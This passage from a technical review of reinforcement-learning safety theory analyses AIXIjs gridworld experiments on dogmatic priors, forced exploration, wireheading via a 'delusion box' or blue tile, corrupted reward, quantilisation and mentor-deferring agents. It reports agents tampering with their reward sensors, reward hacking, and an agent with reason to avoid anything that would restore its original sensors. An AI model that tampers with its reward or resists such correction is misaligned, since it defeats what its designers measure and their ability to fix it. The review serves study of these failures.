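To see whether the planner is responsible, we can work out how sure of a trap the agent has to be before it prefers to wait. Let p be its probability that the next tile is a trap. Let T be the value of being trapped, W the value of waiting, and V the value of moving on if the tile is safe. The agent moves if

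pT + (1 − p)V > W

which is the same as

p < (V − W) / (V − T)

With a discount factor of 0.99 and an unlimited planning horizon, a constant reward is worth 100 times its amount per step, so waiting is worth −100 and a trap −500. V depends on what the agent expects to find. For example, V is about 5,000 if the agent expects to search for 39 steps and then stay on a standard dispenser. For a planner that looks six steps ahead without discounting, waiting is worth −6 and a trap −30.

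| Planning | What the agent expects if the tile is safe | V | Moves if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, γ = 0.99 | A dispenser on that tile | 7,475 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited, γ = 0.99 | A dispenser after 39 steps | 5,000 | 0.93 |
| Six steps | A dispenser on that tile | 448.5 | 0.95 |
| Six steps | About a 6 percent chance of one payout | 0 | 0.20 |
| Six steps | No reward within reach | −6 | 0 |

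The agent in the demo would stay paralysed even with unlimited planning. At 99 percent, it would leave only if V were above 39,500, and even a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 at every step from the start would be worth only 10,000.

With a milder prior, though, the planning horizon can determine whether the agent explores. If the agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a trap and expects to reach a dispenser after 39 steps, it will go if its planning is unlimited. A six-step plan doesn't extend as far as the dispenser, and if V is 0 within those six steps, the agent stays in the corner, just as it would with the 99 percent prior. To measure how strong a prior must be to stop exploration, an experimenter would have to repeat the runs with longer horizons.

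The threshold also depends on the size of the penalty. Aslanides and colleagues later used a wall penalty of 10 instead of 5. If a trap's penalty were 10 per step, the threshold would fall from 0.93 to 0.85 for unlimited planning with V = 5,000, and from 0.20 to 0.10 for six-step planning with V = 0.

The same formula applies to the theorem, where V is at most 1, T is 0, and W, the value of following π, is above ε. The threshold is therefore below 1 − ε. The dogmatic prior sets the belief in hell at 1/(1+ε), which is always higher than 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, the belief is 0.9901 and the threshold is below 0.99.

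The theorem's escape condition has a counterpart in the maze. With V at 5,000, an agent that is 99 percent sure of a trap would leave the corner if the penalty for waiting were more than 4.45 per step, almost as large as the penalty for the trap.

The demo and the theorem therefore share a mechanism. The agent expects a permanent loss if it tries something new, and its current behaviour produces no evidence about whether this is true. Its prior still gives the truth some weight, so it could learn the truth by trying something new once.

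But the demo provides no evidence that a prior based on program length can have this effect, which is the part of the theorem that troubles theorists, because Aslanides chose a small set of hypotheses and set the probability himself. The danger his agent expects is also fairly ordinary. In a maze where 99 percent of tiles were traps, the same prior would be accurate and the agent's caution would be sensible. The theorem is more general because it shows that a prior can deter AIXI from departing from any computable policy, however arbitrary.

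### Better priors and forced exploration

Some people in the online discussion argued that the agent wasn't at fault. Any intelligent agent needs a prior, they said, and if deviating from π probably leads to hell, the agent is right to keep following π. That is a fair defence of the agent's reasoning, but not of its prior, because the belief in hell came from the choice of programming language and not from any evidence.

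Others suggested using an ordinary language such as C++ without adding anything strange to it. Several commenters suspected that the problem arises only in a language built to cause it, though none had a proof. Someone asked whether AIXI could ignore probabilities below one in a billion. This wouldn't help, because the dogmatic prior makes hell very probable.

One commenter proposed leaving the prior alone and starting the agent with a phase of pure learning, in which an operator overrides its choices and makes it try different actions. This would work well in the maze, where a single step onto a neighbouring tile would show that it holds no trap. The random moves in Veness and colleagues' earlier program would also have taken the agent out of the corner. Even the environment ν from the original proof would lose all its weight after one forced departure from π, if some reward followed.

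The objection was that an operator can't know when the agent has explored enough. For example, a prior might give a lot of weight to a world exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if the sun blows up. No learning phase that leaves the sun intact can correct this belief.

Repeated episodes would also weaken the threat, because no hell is permanent if the world restarts from time to time. According to one commenter, AIXI can then converge on optimal behaviour, provided it gradually gives more weight to the future.

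Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more than its prior recommends. They mention BayesExp, as well as optimistic agents, which act on favourable hypotheses. The optimality theorems for BayesExp and the later Thompson sampling and Inq agents don't require the prior to give the truth any particular amount of weight, so a dogmatic prior can delay these agents but not stop them forever.

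The delays could differ greatly. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that a neighbouring tile is a trap, and its only other hypothesis is that the tile is safe. Testing the tile would give it 0.08 bits of information on average. Inq, with its constant η set to 1, would move onto the tile with a probability of at least 0.08 at each step, so it would do so within about 12 steps on average. BayesExp would move onto it by about step 154 if its threshold declined as 1/√t. A Thompson sampler that drew a new hypothesis every six steps would need about 600 steps on average to draw the safe one, and would have a 28 percent chance of drawing it within a 200-step run.

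The published AIXIjs experiments with these agents don't test this. Catt's commands for the Inq experiments, on the web page *Roger the robot :)*, don't set a bad prior.

The agents would step onto the tile just as readily if it really were a trap. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent that tries everything will learn how its world works if it survives, but even a commenter who favoured more exploration in the online discussion expected such an agent to kill itself. Leike ends his slides by asking whether we want asymptotic optimality at all.

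An agent needs a good prior to explore safely, even if it explores at a minimum rate that doesn't depend on the prior. One commenter gives the example of an experiment that would distinguish between two theories of physics, both consistent with everything observed so far, but would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is, and the existing observations can't settle that, so the agent has to rely on its prior.

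## Wireheading and corrupted reward in gridworlds

In wireheading, an agent earns plenty of reward by altering the signal its designers use to measure its work. A better prior or more exploration can help an agent that earns too little reward, but neither prevents wireheading. The name comes from experiments in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) class wireheading as a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a reward.

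### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that every observation and reward passes through on its way from the environment to the agent. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action for the environment and a small program for the box. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to output any observation or reward.

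An agent that maximises reward will program the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be its probability that it has a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if worlds without a box always pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

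P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects to earn 0.5 per step without tampering will tamper once it is 67 percent sure that the box works, and one that expects 0.9 will do so at 91 percent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become this confident. AIξ may stop exploring earlier and so might never find the box.

Ring and Orseau also considered two agents that don't maximise reward. One has a fixed goal, which it recognises from its observations, and the other gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly. The goal-seeking agent programs the box to show the goal as already achieved, if this is quicker than achieving it. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show something perfectly predictable. Both have to replace their view of the world to do this, whereas the reward maximiser can change only its reward and still see everything else.

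Only their knowledge-seeking agent, a close relative of the Square agent in AIXIjs, had no lasting use for the box. The agent wrote the box's program itself, so the output can't teach it anything about the world behind the box. (Ring and Orseau call these results statements with supporting arguments, since not all of them have rigorous proofs.)

They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, a reward maximiser with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because the box supplies the maximum reward for as long as the agent exists to program it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) mentions the more alarming possibility that stable wireheading could require control over all existing infrastructure.

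### Utility functions defined on the world

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should maximise a utility function of the state of the world, as represented in its own model, instead of a reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two kinds of agent in a setting with one action and one reward. If B holds the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to, the two agents value an action a as follows:

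- Reward maximiser: V(a) = Σ B(s|a) · B(r|s) · r
- Utility maximiser: V(a) = Σ B(s|a) · u(s)

Here s is the resulting state of the world, r is the reward that the agent's sensor reports, and u is the utility function. A chess program of the first kind can get full value by making its sensor report a win. The second formula doesn't include r, so a chess program of the second kind has to win the game to get full value, provided u refers to the board.

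The proviso matters because the sensor is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a utility function that equals whatever the sensor reports. This is a valid function of the world's state, but an agent that maximises it will tamper exactly as a reward maximiser would. They prove that the incentive to tamper disappears if the utility function depends only on the world outside the sensor. But then someone has to write a function that picks out the chessboard, and not the camera pointed at it, from the agent's internal representation, which may be very hard if that representation is a neural network. The agent also needs an accurate model. Hibbard responds in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

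An agent could instead learn the utility function from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter show that a straightforward version of this agent wireheads too. Suppose it can choose between a neutral chess position, worth 0, and losing the game. It assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth 1. Losing has an expected utility of −1/3, so the agent ought to choose the neutral position. But it could also lose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second hypothesis predicts that reward for a loss, so the agent would then be certain that losing is worth 1. It therefore values this plan at 1 and carries it out.

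Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to forbid any action that makes the agent's forecast of the reward disagree with its current beliefs about utility. In the example, tampering would make a reward of 1 certain, but the agent assigns only a 1/3 probability that a loss deserves that reward. The rule therefore forbids tampering, and the agent chooses the neutral position. They tested the rule in a toy program with 20 states, which combined five situations with four settings of the sensor. The reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum. Under most settings, the rule allowed the other agent to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

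The rule doesn't exclude utility functions that refer to the sensor. One such function, "whatever the sensor reports", fits every reward the agent could receive, so no reward counts as evidence against it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* states the problem more generally. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

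### The AIXIjs demo

Aslanides built a small version of the delusion box into AIXIjs. It is an ordinary maze except for a blue tile, which modifies the agent's sensors when the agent steps on it. Every reward after that is the largest integer that JavaScript handles safely, about 10^16.

In a run shown by Aslanides, AIξ first looks for the dispenser as usual. When the blue tile comes within its six-step planning horizon, it abandons the search and heads straight for the tile. Once there, it gets the same enormous reward for every action, so it has no reason to prefer one to another.

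The agent evidently knew what the tile does before reaching it, since setting off for a tile it had never visited makes sense only if its model already predicted the reward. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) extends the demo and describes an agent that knows every cell of the maze at the outset except the dispenser. This fits the location model. If every hypothesis in that model includes the blue tile, the agent is certain of the tile's effect from the first step, so P is 1 in Ring and Orseau's terms.

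The demo therefore doesn't show an agent discovering that it can tamper with its reward. Whether an agent could discover this depends on its model class. The standard Dirichlet model, for example, has four types of tile, none of which alters the agent's sensors. An agent with that model might step on the blue tile by accident, but it couldn't plan to wirehead there.

The blue tile's reward is also too large for the choice to be difficult. Six dispenser rewards in a row total 600, and a single reward from the blue tile is worth more than ten trillion times as much. The choice would be closer if rewards stayed within a fixed range, as they usually do in the theory. Suppose the tile set every later reward to 100, the most a dispenser can give, and the agent was already standing on a dispenser with θ = 0.75. With unlimited planning and a discount factor of 0.99, it would leave for a blue tile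 up to 29 steps away. With six-step planning and no discounting, it would leave only if the tile was one or two steps away.

So a cap on the reward would not remove the incentive to tamper in the maze. It may not be enough for trained agents either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a reward for relieving simulated needs, with a provable limit on the total. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, still wireheaded in both tasks. They relieved their needs directly and left the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned them more reward at every setting checked. This failure differs from the one in the maze, where tampering is the best plan for an agent that cares only about reward. A modest penalty for resetting the needs restored the intended behaviour.

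Aslanides says that wireheading is almost by definition the most rational course for a reward maximiser. I think that is the right reading of his demo, which mostly illustrates the definition. The demo also shows how little the agent's earlier behaviour reveals. Until the blue tile comes within range, the agent searches for the dispenser just as its designer would want, but only because its planning horizon is short. Better planning would make the agent more useful in the standard maze, but here it would lead the agent to the blue tile sooner.

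The modified agent's final behavior is also less harmful than the theory suggests. The agent is idle because nothing in the maze can undo the modification. If another tile restored the original sensors, the agent would have a reason to avoid it. It would also have a reason to keep away a second robot that could restore them, which is closer to how Ring and Orseau's survival agent behaves.

AIXIjs could also test their claim about knowledge-seeking agents. With the location model, the reward is the only evidence about where the dispenser is, and the blue tile destroys that evidence. The Kullback-Leibler agent should therefore avoid the tile while it still has something to learn.

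### Partially embedded agents

The blue tile breaks AIXI's assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) attribute this assumption to traditional models of rational action in general. A real machine's actions can affect its own sensors, memory and code. No satisfactory theory of such an agent exists yet, so Majha and colleagues studied an intermediate case, which they call a partially embedded agent. They started with AIXI and moved some of its parts into the environment one at a time.

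They distinguish six parts that the agent might alter, and they built AIXIjs tiles for the first four. (The tile for the reward signal is the original one.)

| Part | When the agent has a reason to alter it | Effect of the AIXIjs tile |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Whenever it can | Replaces every later reward with about 10^16 |
| Reward function | Whenever it can | Gives every state the maximum reward |
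| Observation signal | If its reward depends on its observations | Replaces later percepts with ones that show dispensers that always pay |
| Observation function | If its reward depends on its observations | Makes every location look like such a dispenser |
| Belief | If its reward depends on its beliefs | None |
| Belief update | If its reward depends on its beliefs | None |

Overwriting a sensor's output tampers with a signal, while rewiring the sensor tampers with a function. The middle column comes from causal diagrams. If reward depends directly on the state of the world, an agent gains nothing by faking its observations. But a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt can gain by closing its eyes. Rewarding the robot for what it believes about the room would prevent this, because closing its eyes doesn't convince it that the dirt has gone. The robot could still edit its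 stored belief or replace the code that updates it. Majha and colleagues leave open whether exact Bayesian updating would rule this out, and they ran no experiment on it.

Majha and colleagues tested the four tiles in grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20, and the agents wireheaded with each tile, though not in every run. Agents with a long enough horizon wireheaded consistently, while those with a short horizon sometimes missed the opportunity. The sampling planner makes such misses likely. If the tile is six steps away along a corridor, only one of the 15,625 possible sequences of six actions reaches it, and the standard planner samples 600 futures. They don't report how many runs they made or how often the agents missed.

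The four results are not fully independent, because whichever part a tile alters, the agent's model predicts very high rewards from then on, and the planner acts on that prediction alone. A more demanding test would use cases where the diagrams predict no incentive. For example, a tile could corrupt the observations of an agent whose reward doesn't depend on them. The diagrams imply that this agent has no incentive to step on the tile, so if it went there anyway, they would be missing something.

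Majha and colleagues call all six kinds of tampering wireheading. They conjecture that an agent's goals can otherwise conflict with its designer's only through specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without altering any of its own parts. Under their definition, an agent that corrected a mistake in its own reward function would also be wireheading, which they accept as a drawback.

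*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reserves "wireheading" for direct tampering with the reward signal. By that definition, only the original blue tile allows wireheading. The second tile allows tampering with the reward function, and the two observation tiles allow tampering with the function's inputs. The post also warns that a trained agent's goal need not be its reward function, so changing one doesn't necessarily change the other.

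### Corrupt reward without tampering

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without altering anything, if the reward is wrong in some places. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat this and wireheading as one problem. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. In another, a real program that learned to play a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

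In their model, each state has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which is all the agent receives. A corruption function maps the true reward to the observed reward. In most states the two are equal, but in the shower the observed reward is always 1. Regret is calculated from the true reward only.

Without further assumptions, no agent can do well in every world. Any world with rewards between 0 and 1 has a counterpart in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The robot can't rule out that the shower's reward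 is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

They therefore assume that at most q states are corrupt. They also assume an easy world, in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can miss almost all the true reward available, because the highest observed reward may be in a corrupt state. An agent that knows about the possible corruption and tries to maximise its expected true reward can fail just as badly, because it still settles on one particular level of observed reward, which in the worst case comes from a corrupt state.

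### Quantilisation

Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to make the agent optimise less. A quantilising agent, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor, doesn't choose the best-looking option. It picks at random from all the options that look good enough. Their version works as follows:

1. Walk at random until it has visited every state.
2. List the states with an observed reward of at least δ.
3. Pick one of them at random, with equal probabilities, go there and stay.

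A calculation shows why this helps. Let |S| be the number of states. Under the assumption that high rewards are common, at most a share δ of the states have a reward below δ, for any δ, so at least (1 − δ)|S| states make the list. At most q of them are corrupt, so the agent's probability of picking a corrupt one is at most q / ((1 − δ)|S|). Otherwise it gets a true reward of at least δ per step.

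A higher δ improves the reward from an honest state but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt pick more likely. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the average regret per step is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

This is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt and 0.36 if one in 25 is. The guarantee concerns the worst case, in which the corrupt states are exactly where a maximiser would go. If they were scattered at random, choosing at random would not help.

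Everitt and colleagues tested this agent in AIXIjs, in a grid with 25 states. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with two others:

- Q-learning, which made random moves 10 percent of the time
- softmax Q-learning, which chose every action at random but favoured those with higher learned values

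Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average observed reward followed by the average true reward. The last row shows what an agent would average if it followed the three steps above and spent negligible time exploring, and is not an experimental result.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
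| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |
| Calculated from the definition | 0.950 / 0.450 | 0.933 / 0.600 | 0.920 / 0.720 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, however many goal tiles there were. Its true reward was well below the 0.1 it could have earned by standing on an empty tile. Softmax also spent most of its time on the corrupt tile, and its true reward exceeded 0.1 only when there were four goal tiles. The quantilising agent got about as much observed reward as Q-learning in most cases, and far more true reward.

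The agent picks one tile and stays there for the rest of the run, so a run normally ends with a true reward of either about 0.9 per step or about 0. With four goal tiles, it should end up on the corrupt tile in one run out of five. The averages combine these two outcomes, which explains the large standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39 in that case.

The results with a single goal tile are harder to explain. All three values of δ lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the list contains the same two tiles in each case, and the agent should pick each tile half the time. But its true reward fell from 0.378 to 0.049 as δ rose. At δ = 0.8, the result is about nine standard errors below the 0.45 that the definition implies. At δ = 0.2, the average observed reward of 0.838 is lower than the reward on either listed tile, so the agent must have spent a lot of time elsewhere in some runs. The program seems to differ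 from the definition in a way that matters when there is only one goal. With two or four goals, the results agree reasonably well with the calculation, and the differences between thresholds may be due to chance.

The experiment also doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. With one corrupt tile out of 25, the recommended δ is 0.8, which would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64. But the theorem requires that no more than half the tiles have a reward below 0.5, and in this grid at least 21 of the 25 do. So neither the low scores with one goal nor the high scores with four are evidence for or against the theorem.

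These learners aren't universal agents. They observe their exact coordinates, have no Bayesian mixture over possible worlds and don't plan ahead. They therefore had to find the corrupt reward through experience, which is one advantage over the blue tile experiment. But nothing they experienced showed that the reward was corrupt, because only the experimenters had a record of the tile's true reward. The agents would have behaved the same way if that tile had been the best one in the maze.

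Random choice works here only if the agent randomises over states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a world with one uncorrupted state, one corrupt state and many actions, all but one of which lead to the corrupt state. An agent that randomises over actions, as softmax does, almost always ends up in the corrupt state. The quantilising agent randomises over the two states, so it avoids the corrupt one half the time.

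Everitt and colleagues are cautiously hopeful that quantilisation would also make wireheading less likely, because tampering may require a rare and deliberate sequence of actions. It wouldn't help with the blue tile, because the agent begins by visiting every state, so it would step on the tile, and the modification is permanent. Even if the modification were reversible, the modified agent would get the maximum reward wherever it stood, so a maze with 70 open tiles would have 70 corrupt states and only one uncorrupted dispenser. Their theorem covers only corruption that stays the same in each state, and they leave open what happens when an agent can build a delusion box around itself.

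They have more confidence in giving the agent better information. A robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is worth anything. The agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite time if it can check each state's reward from a state known to be safe. It can also do so if it can check each reward from more than 2q different states, at most q of which give wrong reports, because the majority is then right. The gridworld agents couldn't make either check, because they could see each tile's reward only from the tile itself. For an agent that can't check its reward, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* suggests judging each plan by the lowest value that any of the agent's plausible models gives it. At least one of those models would give wireheading a low value.

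## Deadly traps and agents that defer to a mentor

An agent that judges every plan by its worst plausible outcome seldom tries anything new. Asymptotically optimal agents, by contrast, must try everything for their guarantee to hold, including actions they can't undo. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that in a sufficiently dangerous world such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. It also introduces Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, and tests it in AIXIjs mazes with real traps.

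### The incapacitation theorem

The theorem covers any kind of event. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed k-step plan would cause the event with probability at least ε. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments and the true environment contains no "heaven", then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. With rewards between 0 and 1, "no heaven" means that the agent's value doesn't keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. An agent that knew it would always get nearly the maximum reward could safely stop exploring.

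If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to get destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that cannot destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities. That word is too strong for some cases. If the operators fence off the only cliff, the agent can no longer reach the danger but loses very little else.

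The proof compares the true environment with an imaginary one. Suppose the agent tries a certain plan 50 times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. The imaginary environment is identical to the true one until the 51st attempt, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. It is also computable, so a strongly optimal agent has to do well in it too. But this agent never makes the 51st attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same way. In the imaginary one, it keeps passing up a value of 1 while its own value stays lower by a fixed margin, so it isn't strongly optimal. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of attempts.

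For a plan of several steps, the proof adds one step at a time. The agent must take the first step infinitely often, so it is infinitely often in a position where the second step might lead to heaven. The same argument then applies to the second step and each step after it.

The agent therefore keeps trying the dangerous plan for as long as it can. If each attempt is fatal with a probability of at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 37 percent after 100 attempts and less than 1 percent after 500. The agent is forced to try everything because it might reach an imaginary heaven, which is the opposite of what happens under a dogmatic prior, where fear of an imaginary hell stops AIXI from trying anything new.

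Cohen and colleagues state a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents. It requires the dangerous opportunity to take up a lasting share of the agent's time. Their proof works for single actions but has a gap for longer plans. It shows that the agent can't regularly stop one step short of the imaginary heaven, but this doesn't imply that the agent stops there only finitely often, as the proof concludes.

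Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 earns 0.5 per step by staying where it is. Leaving earns nothing on the first step, and even if it earned the maximum reward forever from the second step, it would be worth only 0.5, no more than staying. The agent can rarely take the first step and always turn back, and its average loss will still go to zero. The theorem probably has to be limited to dangers well within the agent's effective horizon.

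Theorists had long known that agents with low regret fall into traps. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, so Cohen and colleagues find it more striking that it is also fatal. They add that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all try everything, whether or not a heaven exists.

AIξ eventually stops exploring. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, it tries an uncertain action early on, but after a failure at step 100 it never tries again. Orseau counted this early stopping against AIXI, but Cohen and colleagues think it looks reasonable in a world where exploration can kill. But stopping early only protects an agent whose prior makes the danger seem likely enough.

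One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out all his life. In the online post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen concludes that exploration isn't safe and that an agent should have a trusted person or system do it instead. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also rejects using algorithms that try every behaviour when the stakes are high, and proposes agents that ask for help when uncertain. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to trained agents that may pursue the wrong goal in new surroundings.

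### Mentee

Mentee has beliefs about two things, the environment and the mentor's policy. At each step it either acts as AIξ would or lets the mentor choose the action. The probability that it defers is

p = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · I(m, k) }

Here m runs over all possible lengths of time under the mentor's control, and k runs from 0 to m − 1. I(m, k) is the information Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. Including these earlier estimates gives the mentor some chance of staying in charge for all m steps. The constant η sets how readily the agent defers.

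The fractions add up to 1, so p can't exceed 1. If the expected information gain from mentoring is one bit per step at every length, and η is 0.1, Mentee defers with probability 0.1.

Mentee's exploration rule is similar to Inq's, but Inq explores by following the plan it expects to learn the most from, while Mentee explores only by following the mentor. Mentee also counts what it learns about the mentor as information.

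Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring goes to 0 and its value in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's. Both results require that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among Mentee's hypotheses, that both priors have finite entropy, and that the effective horizon stays bounded. The mentor doesn't have to be any good at the task.

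Either result alone would be easy to get. For example, an agent that always defers matches its mentor exactly. Mentee achieves both because, like Inq, it has less reason to explore as there is less left to learn. By the time the information runs out, Mentee correctly predicts what would happen under the mentor's policy and under its own, so it would change its behaviour if the mentor's policy were better.

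These results do not make Mentee safe. It can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes an action is harmless, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee covers only performance from the agent's current situation onward, so a trapped Mentee still satisfies it.

A mentor who recognises dangerous actions could veto them, and Cohen and colleagues agree that this would be better. They designed Mentee for dangers that a mentor would never cause but might not recognise, for example because the fatal sequence of actions is long and unfamiliar.

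### Mentee among real traps

The test used 10-by-10 grids with walls, dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and was at least five moves from the start. Each tile had a 20 percent chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step, forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

All the agents used a Dirichlet model that began with equal odds for the four types of tile, a planning horizon of six and a discount factor of 0.99. The planner drew 1,200 samples per action, twice the usual number. Cohen and colleagues set η to 0.1 after trying values from 0.01 to 10,000. They averaged the results over 20 runs with one random seed and reported that other seeds gave similar results.

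Mentee earned more reward than its own mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about one in 15 of its steps (a fraction of 0.067 ± 0.025). Cohen and colleagues plot the average rewards but don't give the numbers.

The size of the penalty largely determines this ranking. An agent that stood on a dispenser from the first step would average only 0.75 per step, while spending just one of 20 runs in a trap lowers an agent's mean by about 1.5. The averages therefore mostly reflect how often and how early each agent fell into a trap. Mentee's mean was higher than that of a mentor who never enters traps, so Mentee probably avoided them in all or nearly all of its runs.

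The design favours Mentee heavily, because only Mentee has a mentor who knows where the traps are. The dispensers are at least five moves away, so an agent has to cross at least four other tiles to reach one. If one tile in five is a trap and the agent can't tell which, its chance of surviving those four is about 41 percent. No method of exploring without a mentor could do much better.

An agent that never moved would probably have beaten the three explorers too. Suppose that waiting carries no penalty and that a neighbouring tile is either a trap or a standard dispenser. Stepping onto it is worth the risk only if the chance of a trap is below 2.4 percent, whether the agent plans six steps ahead or without limit. The prior in this experiment puts the chance at 25 percent, rising to a third once the agent sees that the tile isn't a wall. If the program uses those odds, AIξ would stay on its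 starting tile, neither earning nor losing reward. The original Dirichlet model treated open tiles as safe. Cohen and colleagues didn't include AIξ in the comparison.

That caution would also explain how Mentee survives between its spells with the mentor. Its prior makes it wary of unknown tiles, and the mentor's random walk gradually shows it which ones are safe, so it has good reason to keep to tiles the mentor has already crossed. It can't infer that a tile is a trap because the mentor always turns away from it, since its beliefs about the mentor and the maze are independent.

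The comparison with the mentor is more informative, because both agents had the mentor's knowledge. Mentee learned where the dispensers are, which the mentor never made use of, and went back to them. This shows that Mentee does more than imitate. However, the mentor is easy to beat because it moves at random.

A fairer test would give the other agents the same help. For example, the mentor could control every agent for the first 7 percent of the run, and then each would follow its own rule. If AIξ did as well as Mentee with this head start, the elaborate rule for deferring would have added nothing in this maze.

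The rule may even have reduced Mentee's reward. The probability of deferring declined slowly, and Cohen and colleagues note that the mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser and that the planner was slow to return to it. The decline may have been slow because much of the mentor's time went into teaching Mentee how the mentor moved, which was at random. Mentee considered every policy that picks at random from some set of directions on each tile. There are 15 such sets per tile, so its uncertainty about the mentor started at 391 bits, compared with only about 200 bits for the contents of the maze, where each tile was equally likely to be any of four types.

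Catt, whose main contribution to the paper was this experiment, leaves open how hard the ideal version of Mentee is to compute. The ideal version may be even less computable than AIXI, depending on which mentor policies it considers.

### The pessimistic agent

Mentee's caution comes only from its prior, and it still maximises expected reward. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter build the caution into the agent's decision rule. At each step the agent does the following:

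1. Take the most probable models of the world, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of its belief.
2. Find the policy whose lowest value across these models is highest, and call that value Y.
3. Draw one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and calculate the value X of the mentor's policy in that world.
4. Defer to the mentor if X is greater than Y plus a random positive number, or if Y is 0. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

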